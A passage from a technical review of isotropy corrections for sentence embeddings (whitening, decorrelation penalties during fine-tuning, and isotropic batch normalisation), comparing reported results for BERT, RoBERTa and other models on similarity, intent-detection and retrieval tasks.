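Every correction helped the pretrained models. After fine-tuning, only subtracting the overall mean helped, and the method that had helped most before fine-tuning now lowered scores by 20 points. In BERT, 4.3 of those points came from subtracting the cluster means and the other 15.7 from removing directions within each cluster. The method removes different directions in each cluster, up to 324 in all, so two words with similar meanings can lose different parts of their vectors if they fall in different clusters.

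Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute the losses to fine-tuning, which they say concentrates the information needed for the task in the widest directions. BERT's results fit this explanation, since it lost 2.3 points when the 12 widest directions were removed and only 1.5 when the 700 narrowest were removed. RoBERTa's results show the opposite order, with 1.4 points lost without the 12 widest and 2.5 without the 700 narrowest. Neither experiment removed directions 13 to 68, so much of the information may lie there undetected.

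Both models had been trained on the task that the test measured. Su and colleagues also whitened the vectors of SBERT, which had been trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Whitening with the test sentences raised its average on similarity tests by 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 for pretrained BERT. In Hämmerl and colleagues' translation-trained model, whitening improved translation search from 85.2 to 87.4 percent but lowered the correlation with human ratings on all four cross-lingual similarity tests, by 0.007 to 0.027.

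### Recognising new intents from a few examples

*Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* examined classification. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on one collection of user requests, froze it, and tested it on three datasets with different intents. Each test task had five intents, with two labelled messages for each. They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on these ten messages and used it to label new ones. The table gives the average accuracy over 500 such tasks.

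| Dataset | Pretrained | Pretrained, whitened | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 57.1 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| HINT3 | 52.0 | 65.7 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| HWU64 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 90.6 | 87.2 |

Whitening raised the accuracy of the pretrained model by 11 to 16 points. After fine-tuning, it raised accuracy by two points on BANKING77 but lowered it by more than three on HWU64. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa, which gained 2.4 points on BANKING77 and lost 4.0 on HWU64. With ten labelled messages per intent instead of two, the effects on fine-tuned BERT shrank to between −0.8 and +0.6 points.

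The difference between the datasets may come from their subject matter, though the researchers did not test this. All of BANKING77's messages concern banking, while HWU64 covers 21 domains and the fine-tuning data covered six broad ones. If fine-tuning increased the variance along directions that separate broad topics, those directions would help to classify HWU64's messages but would help little with BANKING77's, and whitening would reduce that variance in both datasets.

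They also tried correcting the representations by training the fine-tuned model further with a contrastive loss. Each message passes through the model twice with different dropout, and the loss pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes the vectors of different messages apart. Isotropy rose, but accuracy fell clearly on both BANKING77 and HWU64. The loss uses no labels, so it also pushes apart messages with the same intent, which undoes part of what fine-tuning achieved.

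### Why equal widths can hurt

Whitening rescales a high-variance direction to unit variance whether the variance comes from word frequency or from the separation between classes. Suppose fine-tuning has produced two equally large classes whose centres lie 20 apart on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. The other 767 axes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and carry no information about the class.

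The average squared distance between two sentences of the same class is 2 × 1² + 767 × 2 × 0.1² = 17.3. Between sentences of different classes, it is 20² more, or 417.3. This is 24 times as large, so a sentence's nearest neighbours nearly always share its class.

Whitening divides squared distances along the class axis by the total variance on that axis, 10² + 1² = 101, and along every other axis by 0.01. The average squared distance becomes 2/101 + 767 × 2 = 1,534.0 within a class and 402/101 + 767 × 2 = 1,538.0 between classes, a ratio of 1.003. The gap of 4 is far smaller than the standard deviation of these distances, which is about 78.

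Whitening also degrades cosine similarity in the same way. Before whitening, the average cosine between centred vectors is about 0.92 within a class and −0.92 between classes. After whitening, the averages are 0.0013 and −0.0013, far smaller than the chance variation of about 0.036 in the cosines of individual pairs.

Whitening preserves the information that separates the classes. Afterwards, the class centres lie 1.99 apart on their axis and the standard deviation around each is 0.0995, so they are still 20 standard deviations apart. A linear classifier that uses only this axis is as accurate as before, but the axis is hard to find from limited data. A classifier that assigns each sentence to the nearer class average, with each average estimated from five labelled sentences, makes almost no mistakes before whitening and is right about 54 percent of the time afterwards. It needs roughly 1,500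 labelled sentences per class to reach 97 percent.

Whitening also changes which directions a classifier learns first. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, analysed a linear model trained by gradient descent on a squared-error loss. When there are more examples than dimensions, the best solution makes the same predictions with or without whitening, but whitening changes how quickly each weight approaches it. By time t, the weight along a direction with variance v has moved a fraction 1 − exp(−vt) of the way from its starting value to its final one.

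In the two-class example, at t = 0.05 the weight on the class axis has moved 99 percent of the way to its final value, and the other weights only 0.05 percent. If training stops there, the classifier has learned the classes and almost none of the noise. After whitening, all 768 weights move at the same speed, so stopping early no longer favours the useful axis. A penalty on large weights also favours that axis before whitening, because the classifier needs only a small weight to use a wide direction.

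Whitening cannot repair representational collapse. If fine-tuning has shrunk the variation along a direction that held grammatical information until it is no larger than the noise, whitening amplifies the information and the noise equally.

### How many sentences the estimate needs

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on frozen sentence vectors from eight models, with and without whitening. They used seven datasets of about 1,500 to 10,700 examples each and averaged the results of five versions of whitening. They report that whitening lowered accuracy in every case, but their results contain one exception among the 56 model-dataset pairs, where one model's accuracy at sorting questions by type rose by 0.1 points.

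Pretrained BERT also lost 3.2 points on average and pretrained LLaMA lost 15.2, so fine-tuning does not explain these losses. In LLaMA 2, whitening raised IsoScore from close to 0 to nearly 1 but lowered average accuracy from 81.4 to 66.4. Forooghi and colleagues note that the loss grows with the number of dimensions, but a comparison of three models on three of the datasets shows that it follows the number of examples per dimension more closely.

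| Model (dimensions) | Dataset | Examples per dimension | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (768) | Film reviews | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| BERT (768) | Question types | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI embeddings (1,536) | Film reviews | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| BERT (768) | Product reviews | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI embeddings (1,536) | Question types | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA (4,096) | Film reviews | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| OpenAI embeddings (1,536) | Product reviews | 2.5 | 9.9 |
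| LLaMA (4,096) | Question types | 1.5 | 29.5 |
| LLaMA (4,096) | Product reviews | 0.9 | 29.6 |

Wadia and colleagues predicted this dependence. They proved that if a network's first layer is fully connected and its starting weights have no preferred direction, gradient descent can learn about the inputs only through the dot products between examples. When there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes every pair of examples equally far apart, so the dot products no longer distinguish similar examples from dissimilar ones. If the whitening also uses the test examples, the network's predictions on them contain no information about the correct labels. When there are many more examples than dimensions, they expect whitening to do little harm. The theorem also covers a linear classifier trained this way on frozen sentence vectors, because the classifier is a network whose only layer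 is fully connected.

Whitening may help few-shot intent detection because a classifier with only ten labelled messages depends heavily on the distances between vectors, and in a pretrained model those distances largely reflect things other than intent. A classifier with thousands of labelled sentences can learn to ignore directions unrelated to its task, so whitening helps it less and still magnifies the noise in the low-variance directions.

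On similarity tasks, Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening helped BERT and LLaMA but not the OpenAI embeddings or models already fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors, such as SimCSE. They conjecture that whitening works only before fine-tuning.

### Where whitening still helped

Search models provide the clearest evidence against that conjecture. In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to match queries with documents, computed μ and W from the training texts, and whitened the vectors before ranking documents by cosine. They measured NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results. With ColBERT, which compares queries and documents token by token, whitening raised the score from 0.590 to 0.630 on web search questions and by about 5 percent on two other collections.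 When they trained ColBERT on the web questions and tested it on one of the other collections, Robust04, whitening raised the score from 0.343 to 0.412, slightly above the 0.402 that ColBERT scored without whitening when trained on Robust04 itself.

Jung and colleagues found that outlier dimensions were still visible in a fine-tuned search model and almost disappeared after whitening. Fine-tuning had evidently left some high-variance directions that had little to do with relevance, much like the word-frequency axis in the first example. Whether whitening helps therefore seems to depend on what causes the high variance, and knowing that a model was fine-tuned gives only a rough indication of that.

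More recent results are also mixed. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening hurt every embedding model tested, and recommends against using it as a default without tuning. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that whitening a Qwen model's vectors and keeping 448 dimensions raised its average score on MTEB, a broad set of tests for text embeddings, by 5.9 percent. The paper's own method did better and needs no calibration text.

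Removing the highest-variance directions is no more dependable. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), deleting the single highest-variance direction helped some models, especially the E5 family, group documents about the same event, but made others worse at it. Deleting the same direction from embeddings of unrelated text sharply lowered scores on MTEB tasks.

*REZE* (2026), which uses whitening as a baseline, computes the statistics from the target task's training set with the final fine-tuned model, then applies the same transformation to every test vector. This avoids using test sentences, but a small training set would still give a poor estimate of the whitening matrix W.

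Discarding the directions with the least variance before rescaling avoids magnifying those that are mostly noise. Su and colleagues found that keeping about a third of the dimensions was close to optimal on most similarity datasets. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened Llama-2-7B vectors to choose training examples, and got the best results by keeping 768 of the 4,096 dimensions.

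Subtracting the mean alone is a much milder correction. It raised the scores of Rajaee and Pilehvar's fine-tuned models by 0.5 and 0.3 points. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, removing the direction of the mean raised classification accuracy by 0.13 to 0.76 points in four models whose vectors shared a large mean. However, the researchers chose the cut-off for "large" after seeing the results.

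## Adding a decorrelation penalty during fine-tuning

Whitening rescales every direction that fine-tuning has widened, including the ones a classifier needs. A decorrelation penalty acts during fine-tuning, so the task loss can keep a useful direction wide. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* introduced two penalties for this purpose, one on the correlation matrix and one based on contrastive learning. Together they raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar banking requests by 4.8 points, but they added almost nothing on a broader collection of requests. The correlation penalty also depends on batch size much more than you would expect from its formula.

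### The correlation penalty

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of n labelled texts and run them through the model.
2. Take the sentence vector of each text, here the last layer's [CLS] vector, which has d numbers.
3. Standardise each dimension over the batch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Compute the correlation matrix R. Its entry r_ij is the average, over the batch, of the product of standardised dimensions i and j.
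5. Subtract the identity matrix I and take the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries.
6. Multiply by the weight λ, add the cross-entropy loss, and update the encoder and the head on the total.

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖R − I‖

The diagonal of R is always 1, so only the correlations between different dimensions affect the penalty. For two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is √(0.81 + 0.81), about 1.27. If the correlation falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.14.

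The penalty has a simple relation to the participation ratio. The squared entries of R add up to d²/P, where P is the participation ratio of the correlation matrix, so

‖R − I‖² = d²/P − d

Lowering the penalty is therefore the same as raising P for the batch. In 768 dimensions, the penalty runs from 0, when all dimensions are uncorrelated, to 767.5, when they all carry the same signal. A penalty p logged during training converts to P = d²/(p² + d), so a value of 300 corresponds to a P of about 6.5.

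### Older forms of the idea

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a penalty called DeCov for image classifiers. They trace the principle to a 1961 proposal by Barlow that a good representation should not be redundant. Earlier researchers had mostly applied it to learning without labels, and Cogswell and colleagues added it to ordinary supervised training. If C is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations over a batch, then

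DeCov = ½ (sum of all squared entries of C − sum of its squared diagonal entries)

The penalty pushes dimension a of an example in proportion to the sum, over every other dimension j, of C_aj times j's deviation from its average in that example. If a and j tend to rise together and j is unusually high in one example, the penalty lowers a in that example. If j is at its average, that pair contributes almost no push.

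In the DeCov paper's clearest test, a network had to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training set, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9. In the test set the two digits were unrelated, so anything the network had learned about predicting one from the other was useless. DeCov raised test accuracy on the right digit from 96.75 to 97.99 percent, and dropout alone raised it to 97.39 (averages of four runs). A decorrelation penalty has a clear purpose here, because the training set contains a correlation that later data lack. Intent classification data might contain similar correlations, though no experiment on the intent models checked for them.

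Cogswell and colleagues point out that DeCov reaches its minimum when all the weights are zero. Halving every activation divides each covariance by 4 and the penalty by 16, but the dimensions remain just as redundant. A penalty on the correlation matrix can't be reduced this way, because shrinking a dimension doesn't change its correlations.

Two 2021 methods for training image networks without labels, Barlow Twins and VICReg, made this family of penalties popular. Barlow Twins gives the network two distorted copies of each image, correlates every dimension of one copy's vector with every dimension of the other's, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. The ones on the diagonal require each dimension to respond to both copies in the same way. VICReg uses separate terms, including one that penalises covariances between dimensions and one that stops any dimension's standard deviation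 from falling below a set value. Both methods must prevent the network from giving every image the same vector. In fine-tuning, cross-entropy already does much to prevent this, since a constant vector can't separate the classes.

### The contrastive penalty

The contrastive penalty works on pairs of sentences instead of pairs of dimensions. It is the dropout-based loss that the researchers had also tried after fine-tuning. If h and h⁺ are the two vectors that one text gets under different dropout, the penalty for text i is

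−ln [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / sum over j of exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ]

averaged over the batch. The sum runs over every text in the batch, including i, and τ is a temperature, set to 0.05. The value is low when a text's two vectors are much closer to each other than to anyone else's.

Because τ is small, modest differences in cosine change the penalty substantially. Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.95 with its own copy and 0.85 with each of 31 other texts. The penalty is ln(1 + 31e⁻²), or 1.65. If the other cosines drop to 0.5, it falls to 0.004. Separating the texts further barely reduces the penalty, so it encourages a margin between sentences rather than equal variance in every direction.

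Applied on its own after fine-tuning, this loss lowered accuracy. As a penalty during fine-tuning it competes with the cross-entropy loss, which pulls messages with the same intent back together. The version with both penalties adds them to the loss with separate weights:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × contrastive + λ₂ × correlation

### Training on some intents and testing on others

*Few-Shot Intent Detection with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zhang, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2022 work, describes and extends the experiments. The training data came from OOS, a collection of user requests in ten domains. Zhang dropped the two domains that resemble BANKING77, trained on six others (commuting, work, home, small talk, utilities and questions about the assistant) and kept travel and cooking for validation. Training stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for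 100 steps.

As in the whitening experiments, the model was frozen for testing, and a logistic regression learned five intents from two labelled messages per intent. Every variant ran with the same five random seeds. The thesis adds a fourth test set, MCID, which contains questions about Covid-19.

| Model | Dataset | Plain | Contrastive | Correlation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BANKING77 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
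| | HINT3 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| | HWU64 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| | MCID | 76.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa | BANKING77 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| | HINT3 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| | HWU64 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| | MCID | 76.2 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 78.0 |

On BANKING77 and HINT3, the gains are several times the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.3 to 0.9 points for BERT. On MCID, the correlation penalty alone gained 1.0 points with BERT and 0.4 with RoBERTa, with a standard deviation of about 1, so those gains could be noise. With BERT, the two penalties together beat whitening the plain model afterwards by 2.7 points on BANKING77 and HINT3 and by 3.4 on HWU64.

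With ten labelled messages per intent, the two penalties together gained both models fewer points than before on BANKING77 and HINT3 but more on HWU64 and MCID. BERT rose from 92.4 to 94.7 on BANKING77 and from 95.2 to 95.8 on HWU64. Although its BANKING77 gain was smaller in points, it removed 30 percent of the remaining errors, compared with 25 percent before.

The HWU64 results fit the isotropy explanation poorly. The correlation penalty raised the partition score on HWU64 from 0.72 to 0.80, as large a rise as on any dataset, but BERT's accuracy rose only from 90.6 to 90.8. On HINT3 the score rose less, from 0.72 to 0.76, but accuracy rose by 3.1 points. Of the three penalty variants, the contrastive penalty raised HWU64's score least, to 0.75, but improved its accuracy most. Across the three variants and the three datasets with published partition scores, the correlation between the rise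 in score and the gain in accuracy is −0.08. These nine overlapping comparisons are weak evidence, but they give no sign that a larger rise in isotropy brings a larger gain in accuracy.

Subject matter is again a plausible reason. HWU64's requests resemble the home, work and utility domains in the training data, so plain fine-tuning had probably already widened the directions they need. Banking questions are further from the training domains, so they may benefit more from a model that has kept more directions in use.

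The setup resembles a probe test because it trains new linear classifiers on a frozen model, so it bears directly on whether a penalty preserves information. But with two labelled messages per intent, a probe's accuracy depends on how easy the relevant direction is to find as well as on whether it still exists. A penalty that only reduced the variance along the dominant directions could produce the same gains. A probe trained on thousands of labelled messages would separate the two explanations, but these tests use at most ten per intent.

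### What the ablations rule out

Zhang tried three versions of the penalty that use the covariance matrix instead of the correlation matrix. All three push the covariances to zero, and they push the variances towards 1, 0.5 or their own average. They scored 82.2, 82.6 and 82.5 respectively on BANKING77, against 83.9 for the correlation penalty and 80.4 for plain training. Zhang attributes the gap from the correlation penalty to the difficulty of choosing the right scale for the variances. That can't be the whole reason, because the version that uses the average variance has no fixed scale and did no better. Like DeCov, this version of the penalty falls when all the vectors shrink, so the model may have partly satisfied it by shrinking them.

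*Batch normalisation*, a standard layer that rescales each dimension to unit variance, raised BANKING77 accuracy from 80.4 to 82.4 by itself, more than half of the correlation penalty's gain of 3.6 points. Adding it to both penalties raised accuracy from 85.2 to 85.6, a gain of about one standard deviation. Equalising variances and removing correlations therefore have overlapping effects, though the penalty provides some benefit that rescaling doesn't.

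An L2 penalty on the model's weights did not match the isotropy penalties on BANKING77, even when tested over a wide range of strengths. Zhang concludes that the gain comes from isotropy and not from a general reduction in overfitting. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since it tested only one other kind of regularisation.

As Zhang increased the correlation penalty's weight λ, the partition score, which measures isotropy, rose, but accuracy peaked at a moderate λ and then fell. This trade-off is expected if a classifier needs more variance in some directions than in others. It also means that isotropy is a poor basis for choosing λ.

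When trained without labels or any cross-entropy loss, the model scored 77.7 on BANKING77 with the contrastive penalty and 76.2 with the correlation penalty. Pretrained BERT scored 57.1, or 73.0 after whitening. The correlation penalty therefore recovered most of the gain from supervised training without using intent labels. Decorrelating the dimensions is unlikely to produce this gain on its own, and the batch size probably explains it.

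### What a small batch measures

Suppose that a model's 768 dimensions were completely independent. The ideal penalty would be zero, but a batch of 32 sentences would not show that. Chance correlations, whose squares average 1/(n − 1), inflate the penalty just as they lower IsoScore in a small sample. There are 768 × 767 ordered pairs of different dimensions, so the penalty comes to about

√(768 × 767 / 31) = 138

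No model can do much better. Because P cannot exceed n − 1, the formula d²/P − d sets a floor.

| Sentences in the batch | Penalty for independent dimensions | Lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 767.5 | 767.5 |
| 8 | 290 | 289 |
| 32 | 138 | 135 |
| 64 | 97 | 93 |
| 256 | 48 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 0 |

Zhang's training details include the learning rate (0.00002), the weight decay (0.001) and the stopping rule, but not the batch size. A reasonable guess is 32, the default in the group's earlier code for training on intents. With λ = 0.04, a penalty of 138 adds 5.5 to the loss. The six training domains hold 90 intents, so a classification head that gives each intent equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 90, or 4.5. With a batch size of 32, more than half of the total loss at the start of training would therefore come from a penalty the model can't remove.

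A constant term in a loss has no gradient, so it does no harm, but noise in the individual correlations does. Two dimensions with a true correlation of 0.1 show a negative correlation in about 30 percent of batches of 32 sentences, and in those batches the penalty pushes them to become more correlated. With batches of 256, this happens about 6 percent of the time. The penalty still pushes in the right direction on average, so weak correlations shrink, but slowly, because some updates cancel others.

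The small batch also changes what the penalty does. Put the standardised vectors in a table Z with one row per sentence. The correlation matrix is ZᵀZ/n, and it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZZᵀ/n, the much smaller table of dot products between sentences. The sum of squared entries is the same for both, so

‖R − I‖² = (sum of squared dot products between all pairs of sentences) / n² − d

where the pairs include each sentence with itself. With independent dimensions and n = 32, those self-pairs make up about 93 percent of the sum, which is why the floor is so high. What the model can mostly change is the rest, the dot products between different sentences. The penalty reaches its minimum when all the sentences in the batch are equally far apart.

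In a small batch, the correlation penalty therefore acts much like the contrastive one, spreading sentences apart. That would explain how BERT learned so much from it without labels, and may explain why it worked well in the intent experiments. With 90 equally common intents, only about 1 percent of the pairs in a batch share an intent, so pushing sentences apart rarely works against the cross-entropy loss. In a batch of 32 film reviews, half of them positive, 48 percent of the pairs share a label, and the penalty would push these pairs apart while the task loss pulls them together. The thesis reports no results for a task with two classes, and the good results with 90 intents should not be assumed to hold for one.

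### Larger batches and running averages

A larger batch lowers the floor, and above 768 sentences the floor disappears. It also changes the effect of λ, so anyone who changes the batch size has to tune λ again. The gradient on each correlation is proportional to r_ij divided by the whole penalty. When the dimensions are nearly independent, the same correlation therefore gets a gradient about 2.9 times as large in a batch of 256 as in a batch of 32.

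The penalty also depends on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 sentences, independent features give a penalty of about 736. Some implementations leave out the square root in the Frobenius norm, which multiplies the gradient by twice the penalty. At a penalty of 138, the gradient is 276 times larger, so λ would have to drop from 0.04 to about 0.00014 to have the same effect.

Gradient accumulation, a common way to save memory by splitting a batch into small pieces and adding up their gradients, does not help. Four pieces of 8 sentences give four penalties of about 290, while the full batch of 32 gives one of about 138. Training on several processors has the same problem unless the code gathers all the sentence vectors before computing R.

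A running average is a cheaper way to get a larger sample. After each batch, the code updates a stored covariance matrix S:

new S = ρ × old S + (1 − ρ) × covariance of the current batch

It then computes the correlations from S. With ρ = 0.9, the average is about as precise as an estimate from 19 batches, or some 600 sentences at 32 per batch. The penalty for independent dimensions falls from 138 to about 32. The code also needs to keep a running average of the means or centre each batch separately, as assumed here. Rudman and Eickhoff's version of IsoScore uses the same idea, mixing in a covariance matrix from a larger sample.

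The stored part of the running average comes from earlier versions of the encoder, and gradients flow only through the current batch, which has weight 1 − ρ. If ρ is very close to 1, the estimate is precise but out of date, and the current step can hardly change it. The thesis used no running average, so its values of λ can't be used as a guide here.

### Choosing λ and recognising failure

Zhang chose the weights by accuracy on the two validation domains.

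| Model | Contrastive alone | Correlation alone | Both (contrastive, correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.7, 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 2.9 | 0.06 | 2.9, 0.13 |

In the combined version, two models of the same size needed correlation weights that differed by a factor of three. For a model with 768 dimensions and batches of 32, a search from 0.01 to 0.15 would cover all of these values, with a run at λ = 0 as the baseline. If the model is meant for reuse, the validation set should include classes it did not train on, because accuracy on the training classes can stay high while accuracy on other classes falls.

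When λ is too high, the cross-entropy on the training data levels off above the value that plain fine-tuning reaches, while the correlation penalty stays close to the lowest value its batch size allows. Isotropy looks excellent, but accuracy on validation classes falls and the representations of sentences with the same label move apart.

When the batch is too small, the logged penalty barely moves. With two sentences, every correlation is exactly 1 or −1, so the penalty is 767.5 whatever the model does, and its gradient is zero. With one sentence, the correlations are undefined. With batches of 8, independent dimensions score only one point above the lowest possible penalty. Computing P on several thousand held-out sentences before and after training shows whether the penalty helped. If P has not risen compared with a run without the penalty, the penalty has done nothing useful, whatever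 the training log shows.

If a dimension is constant across the batch, its standard deviation is zero, and dividing by it makes the loss undefined ("NaN" in most software). A nearly constant dimension is harder to notice. Its gradient grows in inverse proportion to its standard deviation, so a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.001 can get a gradient 500 times as large as one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual sign is a sudden jump in the size of the gradient.

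The standard fix is to add a small constant to each standard deviation before dividing, but if the constant is too large, the model can lower the penalty by shrinking dimensions, as it can with DeCov. A dimension whose standard deviation falls far below the constant appears uncorrelated with all the others. In a batch of 32, shrinking one independent dimension this way removes about 49 from the squared penalty and adds back only 1, because its diagonal entry falls from 1 to nearly 0. Logging the smallest standard deviation reveals the problem, and a term like VICReg's, which keeps each standard deviation above a minimum, prevents it.

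### A retest with more labelled data

The main later test of the regularised model comes from the same thesis. Zhang compared three starting points: pretrained BERT or RoBERTa, the model from plain intent training, and the model trained with the isotropy penalties. This time the classifier had to choose among all the intents in a dataset, and the encoder was not frozen. Zhang fine-tuned each model further, with no isotropy penalty, on 5 or 10 labelled messages per intent. The table gives average accuracy over the same four datasets, from five runs each.

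| Model | Messages per intent | Pretrained | Plain intent training | With isotropy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| BERT | 10 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa | 5 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | 10 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.2 |

Adding the penalties improves on plain intent training by at most 1.2 points, and does slightly worse for RoBERTa with five messages. On individual datasets, the standard deviation between runs was often above 1 point, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

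Having more labelled messages does not explain the drop. In the frozen tests with ten messages per intent, both penalties together still gained 2.0 points on average for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 here. The difference must come from the larger set of intents, the further fine-tuning, or both. The further fine-tuning seems the likelier cause, since it uses cross-entropy alone and can change the geometry the penalty produced.

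Zhang also added two steps to direct fine-tuning of the regularised BERT: training on extra text generated by a language model, and repeatedly training BERT to match its own earlier outputs. With five messages per intent, the resulting model reached 73.5 on BANKING77 and 80.2 on HWU64, compared with 72.9 and 77.7 when the same procedure started from pretrained BERT. No run started from plain intent training, so it is unclear whether the isotropy penalty or the extra intent data produced the gain.

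## Rescaling correlated dimensions before the classifier

A correlation penalty affects the sentence vectors only through the loss, and its gradient is noisy in small batches. Isotropic batch normalisation, which Zhou, Lin and Ren proposed in *IsoBN*, rescales the [CLS] vector just before the classification head and leaves the loss unchanged. It shrinks a dimension more when more of the other dimensions are correlated with it. Average scores on seven GLUE tasks rose by about one point, mostly because of gains on the small datasets.

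### A head that barely moves

The method responds to two observations about ordinary fine-tuning. The classification head starts with random weights, and Zhou, Lin and Ren compared these with the final weights along the ten widest directions of the sentence vectors. They were almost identical. For RoBERTa on the grammaticality task CoLA, the cosine between them was 0.9997, an angle of 1.4 degrees. They also divided the variance of the head's outputs among the principal directions:

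output variance from direction i = v_i × (w·u_i)²

Here v_i is the variance of the sentence vectors along direction u_i, and w is the head's weight vector for a class. The first direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the output variance throughout training. The fine-tuned head consistently overweighted the top directions relative to a logistic regression fitted to the same data.

The second observation largely follows from the first. Random weights favour no direction, so (w·u_i)² has the same average for every direction u_i, and each direction affects the output roughly in proportion to its variance. On the inference task RTE, a single direction accounts for 88 percent of the variance in pretrained BERT's vectors, so a random head that hardly changes during fine-tuning will keep relying on that direction.

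This doesn't prove the model fails to learn, because the encoder can move the sentence vectors to suit a fixed head. The head's starting weights still matter. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the random seeds. The head's starting weights and the order of the training data contributed about equally to the variation in scores, and some starting weights did well on all four tasks. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, found that the training loss and accuracy at the start of fine-tuning determine how far the vectors can move from their pretrained positions.

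### Why not whiten every batch

Whitening would give every direction equal influence, but it is hard to do during training. On the paraphrase task MRPC, the standard deviations of BERT's [CLS] dimensions range from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies rounding errors, and the 16-bit numbers that many training runs use cannot represent 10⁻¹⁰. In a small batch, most directions also have no variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

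The usual whitening formula has another problem, which Huang, Yang and colleagues call stochastic axis swapping in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018). The formula sorts the principal directions by variance. If two directions have similar variances, their order can change from one batch to the next, so the same sentence gets its coordinates in a different order and the next layer multiplies them by the wrong weights. A four-layer network that used this formula to classify handwritten digits did about as well as random guessing. Rotating the whitened vectors back to the original axes solved the problem.

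With batch whitening, a sentence's whitened vector depends on the other sentences in the batch, which adds noise. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, found that this noise grows with the number of dimensions. A network with 256 units per layer and batches of 1,024 trained better with ordinary batch normalisation than with full whitening, and best when the units were whitened in groups of 16.

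Batch normalisation (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) avoids these problems by treating each dimension separately. It subtracts the dimension's batch average and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. This corrects unequal variances but leaves the correlations unchanged. If 768 dimensions all carry the same signal, it produces 768 copies with unit variance, and the participation ratio is still 1.

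Rescaling has had mixed results as a partial remedy. Zhou, Du and Ren (2019), in *Improving BERT Fine-tuning with Embedding Normalization*, rescaled the vectors with fixed statistics from the pretrained model. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation lowered BERT-base's average on RTE from 71.1 to 69.4, while dividing by the root mean square without centring raised it to 72.4. They suspect that the first method magnified noise in dimensions with very low variance. Zhou, in *Efficient Task Adaptation with Normalization*, reports the same figures and concludes that these methods help on some datasets but have no effect or do harm on others. For image models, *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) found that batch normalisation before the classifier can improve fine-tuning considerably when the dataset is small or training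 is short. Longer training lets the model correct the scales itself.

### The scaling factor

Zhou, Lin and Ren noticed that the dimensions of BERT's [CLS] vectors form a few large clusters with high correlations inside each one. They simplified this by treating the dimensions in a cluster as exact duplicates and different clusters as uncorrelated. The factor for dimension i is then

θ_i = 1 / (σ_i γ_i), with γ_i = ρ_i1² + … + ρ_id²

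where σ_i is the standard deviation of dimension i and ρ_ij is its correlation with dimension j. Under the simplification, γ_i is the size of the cluster. With partial correlations it becomes a soft count, so a dimension that has a correlation of 0.5 with ten others and none with the rest has a γ of 3.5.

In an example with three unit-variance dimensions, the first two are duplicates and the third is independent. Each duplicate has correlations of 1, 1 and 0 with the three dimensions, so its γ is 2, while the third dimension's γ is 1. The method divides each dimension by its γ, which halves the duplicates and leaves the third unchanged. If the head gives both duplicates the same weight, together they affect the output as much as one unscaled copy with that weight would.

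In terms of variance, however, the division goes too far. It reduces the variance along the duplicates' shared direction from 2 to 0.5, while the third dimension's variance stays at 1. This reverses the imbalance and leaves the participation ratio at 1.8. Dividing by √2 would have made the two variances equal. The choice of divisor matters for a head with random weights, because its weights on the two duplicates partly cancel.

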